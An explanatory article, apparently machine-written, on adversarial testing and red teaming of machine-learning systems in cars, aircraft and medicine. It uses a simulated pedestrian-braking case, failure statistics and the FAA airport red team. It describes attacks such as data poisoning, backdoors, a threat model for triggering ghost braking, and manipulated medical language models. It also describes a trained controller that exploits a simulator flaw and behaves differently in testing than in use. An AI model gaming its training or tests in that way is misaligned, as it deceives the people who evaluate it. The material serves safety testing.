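# Adversarial testing of machine-learning pipelines in safety-critical systems

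## The machine-learning pipeline in a safety-critical system and the limits of ordinary testing

Adversarial testing checks a machine-learning system with the data, inputs and situations most likely to make it fail, whereas ordinary testing measures how often the system gets typical cases right. The difference matters most in safety-critical systems, whose failure can kill or injure people or do serious damage. The main examples are cars that brake or steer by themselves, aircraft systems and medical devices.

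A machine-learning model is a large set of numbers that a training procedure has adjusted until the model's outputs match a collection of examples. Engineers do not write its rules as they would for a conventional program, and reading the numbers rarely shows where the model goes wrong. Engineers therefore depend on tests and on knowing how the model was produced. The machine-learning pipeline is the full process, from collecting and labelling data through training, packaging and deployment to monitoring and retraining.

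### A pedestrian detector and its brake

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) documents one such pipeline almost completely. SMIRK is an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians. It exists only in a driving simulator, and its developers warn against ever putting it in a real car. They published the data, model, tests and a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. SMIRK's stated use is easy driving on a country road on a clear day, with no other traffic, a top speed of 70 km/h and at most one pedestrian.

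A radar tracks whatever is ahead of the car. When the software calculates that a collision is less than four seconds away, it passes the latest camera image to the pedestrian detector, a neural network that draws a box around anything it classifies as a person. A second network rejects the image if it differs too much from the training images. A few hand-written rules then reject physically impossible detections, such as a flying pedestrian. If the object passes all these checks, the car brakes at full power.

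The pipeline behind that detector starts with data collection. The SMIRK team scripted 4,928 short scenes in which eight different figures walk or run across or along the road, plus 100 scenes with cones, spheres and other shapes that should not set off the brake. A carmaker would also want footage from real roads. Data can be wrong without any malice. The simulator's catalogue contained no girls or female road workers, so the detector never trained on either. *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components* (Smith, Martinez and colleagues, 2023), from Sandia National Laboratories, an American government laboratory, describes training data that do not match the conditions of use as a key limitation of machine learning. It also notes that many teams start from public data sets, and that someone who can alter such a set can deliberately plant bad examples in it, which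 is called data poisoning.

The next step is labelling, which means marking where the pedestrian is in each image. The simulator did this automatically for SMIRK. With real footage, people usually do much of the work, and they can make mistakes or mislabel images on purpose. Automatic labels can also mislead. Borg and colleagues show an image in which a sensible detection counted as an error, probably because a single pixel of the pedestrian below a visible arm stretched the "correct" box too far.

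In training, an algorithm adjusts the network's roughly 7.5 million parameters to fit the labelled images. The SMIRK team also had to choose how confident the detector must be before its output counts as a pedestrian. They chose 0.448, which kept false detections to about one per thousand images on data set aside for the purpose. A higher threshold would make the system miss more people, and a lower one would make it brake unnecessarily more often. The training code usually depends on third-party software, which may contain known security holes.

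Packaging turns the result into something a car can run. SMIRK's detector is a file of about 14 megabytes. Smith and colleagues note that an intruder can tamper with the system at this point without any clever mathematics, by replacing the file, changing part of it, or editing a threshold setting.

After deployment, dirt or low sun can spoil the camera's images, and an attacker can tamper with the scene in front of the lens or with the data on their way to the model. The training data also become outdated as the world changes. Smith and colleagues give the example of a system that recognises vehicles and needs updating as manufacturers release new ones. Engineers therefore monitor the system and retrain it on fresh data, which exposes it again to every earlier source of corruption. Monitoring can also miss failures. For example, a log that records only the occasions when the car braked will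 omit the pedestrians the system failed to detect.

Which of these routes an attacker could take depends on the threat model, which describes the attacker's goals, knowledge, access and resources. The SMIRK safety case has no threat model. It follows ISO 21448, an automotive standard that covers foreseeable misuse but not deliberate attacks.

### Faults, failures and hazards

Safety engineers distinguish between faults, failures and hazards. A fault is a defect in the system, such as a wrong label, a badly set threshold, or learned parameters that work poorly on small figures. A failure is an event in which the system, or part of it, does not do what it should. A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm in unfavorable circumstances. A fault can remain in a system for years without causing a failure, and most failures hurt nobody.

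Borg and colleagues identified two hazards for the emergency brake: missing a pedestrian, and "ghost braking", in which the car brakes hard for something that is not a person. They rated missing a pedestrian as more severe, but an attentive driver can still brake in that case. Ghost braking can also kill, and the driver has almost no chance to counteract it.

Measures that reduce false detections tend to increase missed pedestrians, and vice versa. The team's final check used 158,066 images taken within 80 metres of the car. Adding the second network, which rejects unfamiliar images, cut false detections from 330 to 23 but raised missed pedestrians from 210 to 2,972. Most of the new misses involved a single figure, a male construction worker who had not appeared in the training images and whom the system missed 2,600 times, up from 54. A woman in business clothes was also absent from the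 training images, but the number of times the system missed her rose only from 74 to 87, so novelty alone does not explain the result. The detector still passed, because the requirements allowed it to miss 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres and it missed about 3%.

A model error does not always cause an accident. The camera delivers ten images a second, so if a detector misses a pedestrian in one image and finds her in the next, the error delays the car's response by a tenth of a second. Other errors result only from how detections are scored. Borg and colleagues count a detection as false if the overlap between the predicted and true boxes is less than half the total area they cover, but a car that brakes for a pedestrian has responded correctly even if the box around her is badly drawn.

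A collision can also happen when the detector works perfectly. In 25 simulated encounters with a pedestrian, SMIRK started braking at the first possible moment every time, but the car still hit the pedestrian in two of them. In one of these, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second, which left about one second to brake. Tests of the model alone would not have revealed this failure.

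### The held-out test set

A model can score well on its training examples by effectively memorising them. Developers therefore hold back some data as a test set and measure the finished model on it. Borg and colleagues used separate sets for development, for the developers' own tests and for final verification, and no human figure appears in more than one set. Engineers from a company that had taken no part in building the model ran the verification.

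Using a held-out score to predict performance in use assumes that the test cases and future cases are independent draws from the same distribution. If that is true, a self-driving car's error rate on a large test set will be close to its error rate on the road. But if the test set has no snow, the score doesn't measure how well the car drives in snow.

Even when the assumption holds perfectly, the average can hide important failures. On the developers' test images, the detector found 99.86% of pedestrians, but it found only 78% in the 778 images where the person was partly in view at the edge of the frame. Those images make up about half a percent of the set, so they barely affected the average, yet they account for 169 of the 191 missed pedestrians. These misses matter because an emergency brake is meant to protect people who step in from the side. The team could see the weakness only because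 it had decided in advance to score that group separately.

Tests of a complete system cover fewer cases because each one takes a whole simulated or real drive. Even after grouping values coarsely, the SMIRK team had 2,430 combinations of the pedestrian's appearance, speed, angle, starting side and distance, and the car's speed. They ran 25, chosen so that every pair of values occurred together at least once, and then repeated them with small random changes. This is a sensible way to reduce the number of tests, but it can miss a failure that requires three particular values at once.

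### How many clean miles are enough

Rare failures are the hardest problem for ordinary testing. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) studied a simulated humanoid that had learned to stand. In the typical case it fell about once in 110,000 attempts. A tester who picked starting positions at random would have needed more than 300,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing a fall, which is more than training had taken. The paper also compared 50 versions of the humanoid from different points in training. Random testing found no failures in 36 of them, so it could not rank those 36.

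A short calculation shows where such numbers come from. Suppose that each run fails with the same unknown probability p, independently of the others. The chance of getting n runs in a row without a failure is then

(1 − p)^n

The tester has seen n clean runs and wants to know how large p could be before that record becomes surprising. Take "surprising" to mean a chance of 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p. So

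p ≈ 3/n

After n independent runs without a failure, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. For a thousand runs, that bound is about three failures per thousand. The 95% confidence means that if the true rate were higher than the bound, n runs without a failure would occur less than one time in twenty.

Uesato and colleagues use a threshold of one failure per 100 million miles for a hypothetical self-driving car company. Setting 3/n equal to 1/100,000,000 gives n = 300 million miles without a failure. Driving 100 million miles without a failure would give only about 63% confidence that the failure rate is below this threshold.

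That rate is close to the death rate on American roads, which was 1.09 per 100 million miles in 2013. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation study by Kalra and Paddock, used that figure as the benchmark for a calculation the field still cites. A fleet of self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's test fleet covered 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015.

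That is the minimum, because it assumes the cars never kill anyone. If they caused deaths at the human rate, estimating that rate to within 20% would take about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Testing for injuries takes far fewer miles. Police reports record about 77 injuries per 100 million miles, so by the 3/n rule about four million miles without an injury would be enough. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone cannot demonstrate safety with respect to deaths before the cars go on sale.

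Ten years later, Waymo has driven the required distance. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, a paper by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, puts the American death rate for 2024 at 1.20 per 100 million miles, which lowers the requirement to about 250 million miles. Waymo's robotaxis had covered 271.3 million miles without a driver by the end of June 2026, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo, or roughly 180 in total, against 3.77 per million for human drivers. The comparison comes from Waymo, although the American car insurers' research institute found a similar reduction, 81%, over an earlier 50 million miles.

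Driving has produced solid evidence about injuries but not about deaths, because Clubic reports that Waymo still has too few miles to treat fatal crashes separately. Waymo also gathered these miles largely by running a public service, whereas Kalra and Paddock asked what a developer could prove before release. The formula also assumes a fixed p, but retraining produces a different model with a different p, so strictly speaking the count of clean miles starts again at zero.

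Random testing is slow when failures are rare, because most runs are uneventful. A tester who has some idea where the failures lie can test there directly. Uesato and colleagues got that idea from earlier versions of the same system, which failed far more often. They trained a second network on those failures to predict which starting conditions were dangerous, then ran the finished system on the conditions with the highest predicted risk. In the median case, they found a fall in 33 attempts where random testing needed about 110,000, and in a driving simulator they found a crash in 5 attempts where random testing needed about 1,000. These results come from simulation only, and the method depends on the finished system failing in ways that resemble the earlier versions' failures. The selected conditions also do not represent normal use, so a test on them that finds no failures cannot go into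 the 3/n formula.

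## What it means to treat a trained model as an opponent

Testers who search for dangerous cases rather than sampling typical ones need a way to choose where to look. They usually imagine an opponent, which can be the environment, a malicious person or the model itself. Each calls for different tests.

### The environment, the attacker and the model

Engineers who test cars and aircraft in simulation mostly use "adversary" to mean the environment. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) describes an adversary, in practice a search program, that picks a sequence of disturbances, such as gusts of wind or a pedestrian's steps. The simulator then works out what happens next. The adversary wins if the result violates a stated safety property, for instance that two aircraft must never be within 500 feet of each other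 horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. The adversary may pick any disturbances, but each sequence has a probability, so testers can weight the failures by likelihood afterwards. The engineers assume that the weather and the traffic will turn out as badly as they can, without assuming that anyone intends harm.

An attacker has a specific goal. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) gives the example of someone who tries to enter a secure building by fooling its face-recognition system. The system must mistake her for someone with permission to enter, not just get her identity wrong. The attacker's gain therefore need not equal the defender's loss, and the defender's worst case may be of no use to her. But she can arrange coincidences that the weather would almost never produce. Work on attackers also tends to leave out the weather. NIST (2025), the American standards institute,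 excludes flaws that cause failures without an attacker from its catalogue of attacks on machine learning, so a carmaker that relied only on it would have no reason to test in fog.

Testers who treat a trained model as an opponent suspect that it behaves well in tests for reasons that will not hold in use. Someone may have planted the bad behaviour, as with a backdoor, which stays dormant until a chosen trigger appears. Training can also produce it by accident, because training keeps whatever scores well, including tricks that only work in the training environment. This undermines the 3/n rule from the previous section, which assumes that every run fails with the same probability p. If the model's behaviour depends on something that differs between the test track and the road, the probability of failure differs too, and a million clean test runs measure it only for the track. The testers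 have to find the condition that switches the bad behaviour on, because more testing of the same kind doesn't help.

### Threat models and levels of access

A tester who imitates an attacker needs a threat model that specifies the attacker's goal, level of knowledge, kind of access and budget. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that even researchers with no interest in security should state one, because without it a claim of robustness is often either impossible to refute or trivially false. For example, the claim "This detector resists attack" is trivially false because an attacker with unlimited powers could rewrite the detector's parameters.

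NIST sorts attackers' goals into three groups: stopping the system from working for its users, making it produce wrong outputs, and extracting private information. An attacker who wants wrong outputs may accept any error or may need a specific one. For example, an intruder at a secure building needs the system to let them in.

Attackers are classified by how much they know about the system. A white-box attacker knows everything about it, including its training data, architecture and any defences. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about its internals but can often submit inputs and see the outputs. A grey-box attacker falls in between, for example knowing the architecture but not the parameters. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) also lists "no-box" attackers, who have neither knowledge nor direct access. Corso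 and colleagues also use "black box" in a second sense, for a system whose internals are open to inspection but too complex to reason about, as a large neural network's are even to the people who built it.

Access means what the attacker can reach. It may include the training data, the source code, the parameters or the inputs during use, or it may be limited to submitting queries. An attacker can have knowledge without access. For example, someone who has downloaded the complete model may still be unable to reach the copy in the car.

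The budget limits how large a change the attacker can make, how many attempts she gets, and how much computing, money and time she can use. Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, attacked widely used systems at their own organisation and seldom succeeded on the first try, even with thorough knowledge of every component. According to NIST, recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. That many queries are easy to send to an image classifier on a website, but on a public road each one requires a car to drive past.

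Here is a threat model for SMIRK, the pedestrian detector from the previous section, supposing that a carmaker ignored its developers' warning and put it on the road:

| Element | Roadside attacker |
|---|---|
| Goal | Make the car brake at full power with no person ahead, so that the vehicle behind hits it |
| Knowledge | White-box, because the developers published the model and its data |
| Access | Can place objects on the road, but cannot touch the car, its software or the training data |
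| Budget | Cardboard, a printer, a week of computing on a home PC and about twenty passes of the car; the object must not look like a person to a human driver |

SMIRK's stated use assumes no other traffic, but the attacker has no reason to respect that assumption. A picture on a roadside billboard would not work, because the car uses its camera only after the radar has calculated an imminent collision. The attacker therefore needs an object in the lane that reflects radar, and its picture must also get past the second network, which rejects unfamiliar images. A test of the detector alone would miss these constraints on the attacker and exaggerate the danger. The last condition in the table is there because most people would want a car to brake for a lifelike dummy.

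Attacks in the table don't have to be invisible, although much research requires them to be. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) looked for a real product that an attacker could fool only with changes no human could notice, and found no compelling example.

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 people who build AI systems and concluded that researchers often assume attackers have more access than outsiders get in practice, including too many queries and too large a share of the training data. Carlini and colleagues defend assuming white-box knowledge with a principle from cryptography, that a defence should not depend on keeping its design secret. A system that withstands a fully informed attacker should also withstand a less informed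 one, but the reverse does not follow. Both positions seem partly right, since white-box tests are better at finding weaknesses and realistic threat models are better at showing which ones are urgent. Testers should report which they used. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots and other machines that act in the physical world, warns against comparing success rates across threat models. A 90% success rate for an attacker who edits the camera's pixels describes a very different risk from the same rate for one who uses a piece of cardboard.

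### Average-case and worst-case loss

Two formulas make the difference between ordinary and adversarial testing precise. Let x be an input, such as a camera image, and y the correct answer. The model's output is f(x), and the loss L(f(x), y) measures how wrong it is. E stands for the average over inputs drawn from normal use. Then

average-case loss = E[ L(f(x), y) ]

For the worst case, let S(x) be the set of allowed changed versions of x. The opponent picks the most damaging one:

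worst-case loss = E[ max over x′ in S(x) of L(f(x′), y) ]

If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the average-case loss is the ordinary error rate. The worst-case loss is the share of inputs for which at least one allowed change produces an error. As Gilmer and colleagues point out, this is still an average over starting inputs, so a low value doesn't guarantee anything about a particular image. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues train networks to minimise the worst-case loss. They trace the approach to the statistician Abraham Wald, who by the 1940s was studying decision rules that minimise the maximum risk.

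A model can do very well on randomly chosen versions of an image and terribly on versions chosen by an opponent. Suppose that every image has a million allowed versions and the model gets exactly one of them wrong. It fails one time in a million on a randomly chosen version, but every time against an opponent who can find the bad one.

Some simple arithmetic suggests why such versions exist. Imagine a model that adds up n pixel values, each multiplied by a weight of size w that may be positive or negative. Now change every pixel by a small amount ε. If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel out, and the total typically moves by about

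ε × w × √n

If an opponent chooses each direction to match the sign of that pixel's weight, nothing cancels, and the total moves by

ε × w × n

For an image with n pixels, the chosen change is √n times as powerful as the random one. That factor is 28 for a 28-by-28-pixel image and 1,000 for a one-megapixel image. Many real networks behave roughly like simple sums when the input changes only slightly. Ordinary training does little to remove the weakness, because the chosen change almost never occurs by chance.

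In 2017, Mądry and colleagues measured the gap on a small network that reads handwritten digits. It got 99.2% of ordinary images right, but only 6.4% after an attack that changed each pixel in the direction that increased the loss. The changes were large, up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their size matters because an opponent who may change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into a uniform grey square, which no classifier could identify. A worst-case figure is only informative if every change in S(x) leaves the correct answer the same. For the pedestrian detector, S(x) could include dirt on the lens and low sun, as long as the pedestrian remains visible.

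### Faulty, exploitable or both

Behaviour is faulty if the system does the wrong thing in conditions it is supposed to handle. It is exploitable if someone or something can bring about a failure repeatedly and on purpose. A camera that drops one image in ten thousand at random is faulty but not exploitable, because nobody can choose when it happens.

However, attackers can exploit many natural failures. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker alters nothing and relies on ordinary inputs that the model gets wrong. Without any mathematics, someone who wanted SMIRK to miss a pedestrian could choose the construction worker it kept failing to detect.

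Stop signs are a harder case. Suppose snow covers a stop sign and a self-driving car drives through the junction without stopping. This behaviour is faulty if the car's stated use includes winter roads, since a careful driver would recognise the octagon or slow down anyway. It is also exploitable, because anyone can get the same result by putting a bag over the sign. A sign with stickers on it stays legible to people, so a classifier that misreads it is clearly faulty. Whether it is exploitable depends on how well the stickers work while the car is moving, because Evtimov and colleagues found that physical attacks on video often worked in some frames and failed in others.

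A tester who treats the environment as the opponent can put snow and stickers in the same set S(x), while one who imitates an attacker will ask how much effort each would take. Gilmer and colleagues note that knocking a sign over takes no expertise and works every time, and that cars must cope with missing signs anyway because the wind blows some down. A car that approaches every junction carefully, or checks a map, is better protected against snow, bags and stickers than one whose classifier has only learned to ignore stickers. The defender may not know whether an odd input is an attack or just something new, which Evtimov and colleagues list among the basic difficulties of securing machine learning.

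A patient might word his medical record to get a particular drug from a prescribing model. If he invents severe pain, and the drug is the right treatment for the pain he describes, the model has worked correctly. A doctor could fall for the same lie. The prescribing process is still exploitable, and the remedy is to check the facts. But if a certain turn of phrase gets him the drug without any change in the medical facts, the model is both faulty and exploitable. Testers can separate the two cases by holding the facts constant and varying only the wording. This works less well when the right answer is disputed, which is common in medicine according to *Deceptive Tricks in Artificial Intelligence*, a review of attacks in ophthalmology.

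The patient is also a much weaker opponent than the one in some published experiments. In *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models in Medicine*, the attacker changed the hidden instructions given to GPT-4, now an old model, so that it would prescribe ibuprofen more often. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* reports that manipulated models recommended ibuprofen to patients with kidney disease, for whom it was inappropriate. Those attackers had access to the instructions, so the results are little evidence of what a patient who can only write in his own record could do.

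The third case is a controller that has learned to exploit a fault in its training simulator. For example, a drone's simulator might check for contact with the ground a hundred times a second and miss an impact at one particular speed and angle. Training rewards fast landings without damage, so the controller learns to slam into the ground at that speed and angle. It scores perfectly on held-out simulated landings but breaks the drone on a real airfield.

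The original fault is in the simulator, but the learned controller is also faulty because it is supposed to land real drones. An outsider may have no way to exploit the controller's fault, but the training procedure did exploit the simulator's. Gilmer and colleagues mention a general name for this pattern, Goodhart's law, in which a measure stops being useful once it becomes the target of optimisation. Testers will never find the problem in the same simulator, whichever cases they choose. They need a different simulator or a real drone.

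### Objections to imagining an opponent

One objection is that nature is not malicious, so planning for the worst case gives a misleading picture of risk. This is partly right. A defence can make a model slightly worse on ordinary inputs, and then it matters how often attacks occur. Let q be the share of inputs that come from an attacker. Suppose that the defended model makes c more errors per ordinary input and s fewer errors per attacked input. It is the better choice only if

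q × s > (1 − q) × c

which rearranges to q > c / (c + s). In one comparison reproduced by Gilmer and colleagues, the defended model was worth choosing only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. Few roads are that hostile. Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, calls it unrealistically optimistic in most cases to assume that an attacker is never present, and unrealistically pessimistic to assume that one always is.

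But searching for the worst case is useful even if nobody ever attacks, because random tests so seldom catch rare failures. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails one time in a billion. If that system makes ten decisions a second, it will fail about once in 28,000 hours of operation, and a fleet of 10,000 cars, each used for an hour a day, reaches that total in about three days. A search can find the failure long before then, but it doesn't measure how often the failure will happen. The objection is therefore a good reason not to read a worst-case result as an accident rate, but it isn't a reason to stop searching. If a strong search finds nothing, that is also some evidence about natural conditions, provided that S(x) contains them, which it does not if, for example, the condition is snow and S(x) covers only tiny pixel changes.

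Testers can treat a model as an opponent despite a second complaint, that it has no intentions. The drone controller doesn't want anything, but the tests require only that its behaviour can differ between test and use, and training can produce such a difference by selection alone. Talk of intentions can even do harm if testers look for a cunning plan and overlook a simple pattern, such as a timestamp that appears only in test data. The lack of intentions also makes testing easier in one respect, because testers can run a fixed model repeatedly and change one condition at a time, whereas a human opponent may change tactics once she notices them. That advantage shrinks if the developers keep retraining until the model passes, because they are then selecting for whatever passes the test.

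The hardest objection to answer is that testers can only try the attacks they think of. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 proposed defences that later work showed to be weaker than their inventors had reported. A tester who thinks only about changing pixels would not try the attack that Evtimov and colleagues describe, which made a car stop or leave its lane by projecting images of pedestrians, stop signs and lane markings onto and around the road.

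Automated search can find failures that no person would have thought of, as it did against superhuman Go programs. Giving the simulated attacker full knowledge of the model (a white-box attack) also helps, but neither method is guaranteed to find the worst failure. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that robustness measured with a white-box attack is only an upper bound on true worst-case robustness, because the search may have missed more damaging inputs. People also decide what goes into S(x), and the search can't find failures outside it.

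Comparing two attackers can reveal a weak search. An attacker with more knowledge or fewer restrictions can always copy a weaker one, so a system should never appear safer against the stronger attacker. Gilmer and colleagues found several papers that reported the opposite, and they treat it as a sign that the stronger attack was badly run.

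## Red teaming as an organisational function and as a technical test

Testers can only try attacks that they think of and, inside an organisation, have permission to try. The organisation decides which system they attack, when and for how long, and what happens to the results, and these decisions can matter more than the testers' skill.

"Red teaming" can refer to an organisational function or a technical test, and a company can have either without the other. The organisational function is a group with a standing mandate to challenge the organisation's plans, assumptions and systems from an opponent's point of view. The technical test is a bounded exercise in which testers attack a particular model or system and report the failures they find.

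### From war games to standing units

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the "red" in red teaming to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812. Blue pieces stood for Prussian troops and red pieces for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the American government in which a red team played the Soviet Union.

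Intelligence failures later led governments to create groups that challenge the reasoning of their own analysts and planners. In 1973, Israeli analysts agreed that Arab troop movements were no threat, and the Yom Kippur War followed. Israeli intelligence then set up a unit called Ipcha Mistabra, roughly "the opposite side", to argue against whatever most analysts believed. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the CIA created a "Red Cell", and the American military opened a school at Fort Leavenworth that teaches officers to question the assumptions in their own side's plans.

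In computer security, red teaming came to mean breaking into systems. In the 1980s, the National Security Agency's red teams imitated attackers to look for weaknesses in classified systems. AI developers mostly took the term from computer security, and Majumdar and colleagues complain that these developers kept the attacks but dropped the questioning of plans.

### What the airport red team's findings were worth

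The American airport red team left an unusually full official record. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up the team of four to eight people after a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988. They secretly tested airport security, for example by trying to get fake bombs onto aircraft. Although their work did not involve machine learning, baggage screeners are also detectors, and two groups of testers measured them in very different ways.

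The FAA's local field offices ran the standard tests. According to the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General (2002), they had to put the fake bomb in an uncluttered bag, turned so that the X-ray operator could easily see it. This was supposed to be fair to the airlines, which hired the screeners. The Red Team hid its device among other objects. Dzakovic (2003), a former leader of the team, claimed in his testimony to the 9/11 Commission that where a field office reported a 90% detection rate, his team would find about 10%. The Inspector General confirmed that the team reported high failure rates throughout its existence, but gave no figures.

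A 2003 letter to the President from the U.S. Office of Special Counsel, which handles disclosures by federal whistleblowers, gives an official count for Frankfurt in 1996. The team planned 60 tests of checked baggage. Screeners missed the first 13 fake bombs, so the FAA paused the tests to let the airlines improve. A few months later they missed another 18, and the FAA ended the project. The 3/n rule also works in reverse. If the tests were independent, 31 misses in 31 attempts show with 95% confidence that screeners were catching fewer than about 10% of such bags. A few dozen hard cases can therefore be enough to prove a system unsafe, even when proving it safe could take hundreds of millions of miles of driving.

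The team sent headquarters a written report after every trip. Headquarters passed summaries to the field offices and sent some airlines letters of correction, but the field offices usually saw neither the letters nor the replies. Nobody at headquarters tracked whether the airlines had fixed the problems, and the team's charter generally didn't include retesting. The FAA also considered the findings unsuitable as grounds for fines, because the team's realistic tests went beyond the standard criteria that the screening companies knew about. After September 2001, the Inspector General ran similar covert tests and found that many of the weaknesses the team had reported were still there.

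Dzakovic accused FAA managers of deliberately suppressing the findings, but the Inspector General did not substantiate the accusation. Dzakovic alleged that his manager had told him not to return to San Juan after bad results there, but the team went back in 1999, 2000 and 2001. The Inspector General didn't check whether those trips repeated the tests that the airport had failed, which weakens this rebuttal. Dzakovic also said that his manager had ordered the team to warn field offices before testing explosive-detection machines, so that the results would look better. The manager did give that order, but failure rates rose slightly afterwards. Dzakovic replied that most of the team had ignored it. The Special Counsel concluded that it made no difference to aviation security whether the FAA had suppressed the findings or grossly neglected them.

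The findings were still useful. After the Frankfurt tests, FAA inspectors trained screeners with X-ray photographs of the bags they had missed. Officials also used the results to press Germany for more layers of security and to argue for better detection machines. The team heard about none of this, which helps to explain why its members believed that nobody had acted.

The Inspector General thought that tracking each weakness until someone fixed it would have led to consistently better screening. Tracking plausibly helps, but later events suggest that it isn't enough. The Transportation Security Administration, which took over in 2002, created a system for tracking recommendations. In 2008, GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that the agency didn't systematically record the causes of failures in its covert tests. Without knowing why a screener missed a bag, managers can respond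 quickly and still fix the wrong thing. News reports in 2015 said that undercover testers had got fake bombs or weapons past the agency's screeners in 67 of 70 attempts.

### Defining the function and the test

An organisational red team needs four things to be more than a source of reports:

- **Mandate:** a written statement of what the team may challenge, including decisions made by people senior to it.
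- **Independence:** the people whose work it challenges don't control its budget, its staff or the wording of its reports.
- **Access to decision-makers:** the team can take a finding directly to someone with the power to change or stop the project.
- **A duty to respond:** a named person must answer each finding by a set date, either by fixing the problem or by recording why not.

The FAA's team had a mandate and was separate from the field offices. It also had access to senior leadership, as Dzakovic says his manager reported directly to the head of aviation security. But nobody had a clear duty to respond to the team's findings. Majumdar and colleagues accept that organisations don't need to address every risk a red team identifies, and a carmaker may sensibly decide that a risk is too small to justify a redesign. However, someone with authority should make and sign that decision.

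A technical red-team test needs a target, a threat model, a budget, a success criterion and a report. Suppose the threat model is the previous section's roadside attacker, who has about twenty passes of the car to make SMIRK brake for an object in the road. The target is a particular version of the whole braking system, not only the detector. The testers have their own budget, perhaps two engineers for three weeks, which can be larger than the attacker's because they may want to try many objects before choosing one.

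The success criterion needs to be fixed before the test starts. Suppose that an object sets off the brakes on one pass in ten, and that the passes are independent. The chance that it works at least once in twenty passes is

1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 0.88

The chance that the attack works at least three times is about 0.32. The same attack on the same car will therefore probably count as a success under one rule and a failure under the other. If nobody has chosen a rule beforehand, the testers will be tempted to use the first and the manufacturer the second. The report should describe every attempt, including failed ones, in enough detail for another team to repeat it.

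Several related activities often go by the same name:

| Activity | Main question | What determines the cases |
|---|---|---|
| Organisational red team | Are the plans and assumptions sound? | The team's judgement, within its mandate |
| Technical red-team test | Can this kind of opponent make this system fail? | The testers, who adapt as they learn |
| Penetration test | Can someone break into this network or building? | The testers, within limits agreed with the owner |
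| Verification | Does the system meet its written requirements? | The requirements |
| Validation | Does the system do what its users need? | The intended use |
| Benchmark | How does this system score against others? | A fixed list, the same for every system |
| Audit | Do practices and records meet a stated standard? | The standard |

These categories overlap. A penetration test of a car's computers is one kind of technical red-team test, although in computer security the defenders usually know about a penetration test in advance and get no warning of a red-team exercise. CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, treats AI red teaming as part of testing, evaluation, verification and validation.

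The differences still matter in practice. SMIRK passed verification despite a blind spot for one construction worker, and a tester playing an opponent would have reported that blind spot as a failure. The FAA field offices' tests with tidy bags worked like a benchmark, and Dzakovic later complained that the new agency still tested on an "audit" model instead of an "adversary" model.

### The whole life cycle or only the model

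Majumdar and colleagues propose red teaming at two levels. System-level red teaming covers seven stages of a system's life: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. Model-level red teaming attacks the trained model. They argue that AI developers mostly do model-level red teaming, on products they have already built, whereas red teams originally challenged a plan before anyone approved it.

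For an emergency brake, the team would ask at inception whether the car needs a learned detector at all and what the brake must never do. At the design stage, it would look at how the parts interact and whether drivers will come to rely on the brake too much. It would then ask which people are missing from the data. During development, it would ask who could alter the code or the outside software it depends on. Before deployment, it would check what the car does if an update fails halfway. During maintenance, it would ask when to retrain, since both an outdated model and a new one carry risks. Retirement is also risky, because engineers may assume that the replacement handles everything the old system did.

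Model-level red teaming looks for a model's limits and the unusual cases in which it behaves unexpectedly. For techniques, Majumdar and colleagues rely on a study by Inie and colleagues, who interviewed people who attack language models and catalogued 12 strategies and 35 techniques. Majumdar and colleagues want the model-level and system-level teams to share what they learn with each other. If the model-level testers discover that a detector misses people at the edge of the picture, the system-level team should ask whether the car can rely on it at junctions. If the system-level team learns that taxi firms plan to use the car mostly at night, the testers should attack the detector with night scenes.

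The paper argues for this arrangement but doesn't test it, for instance by comparing what two companies found with and without system-level red teaming. It also acknowledges that coordination would be difficult and that methods from computer security may not transfer well to AI. In car and aircraft companies, safety engineers already analyse hazards at the design stage, so a team that covers all seven stages could duplicate much of their work. The team would still be useful if it could challenge the assumptions behind their analysis, such as that the tested model is the one in the car.

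### Red teamers inside their organisations

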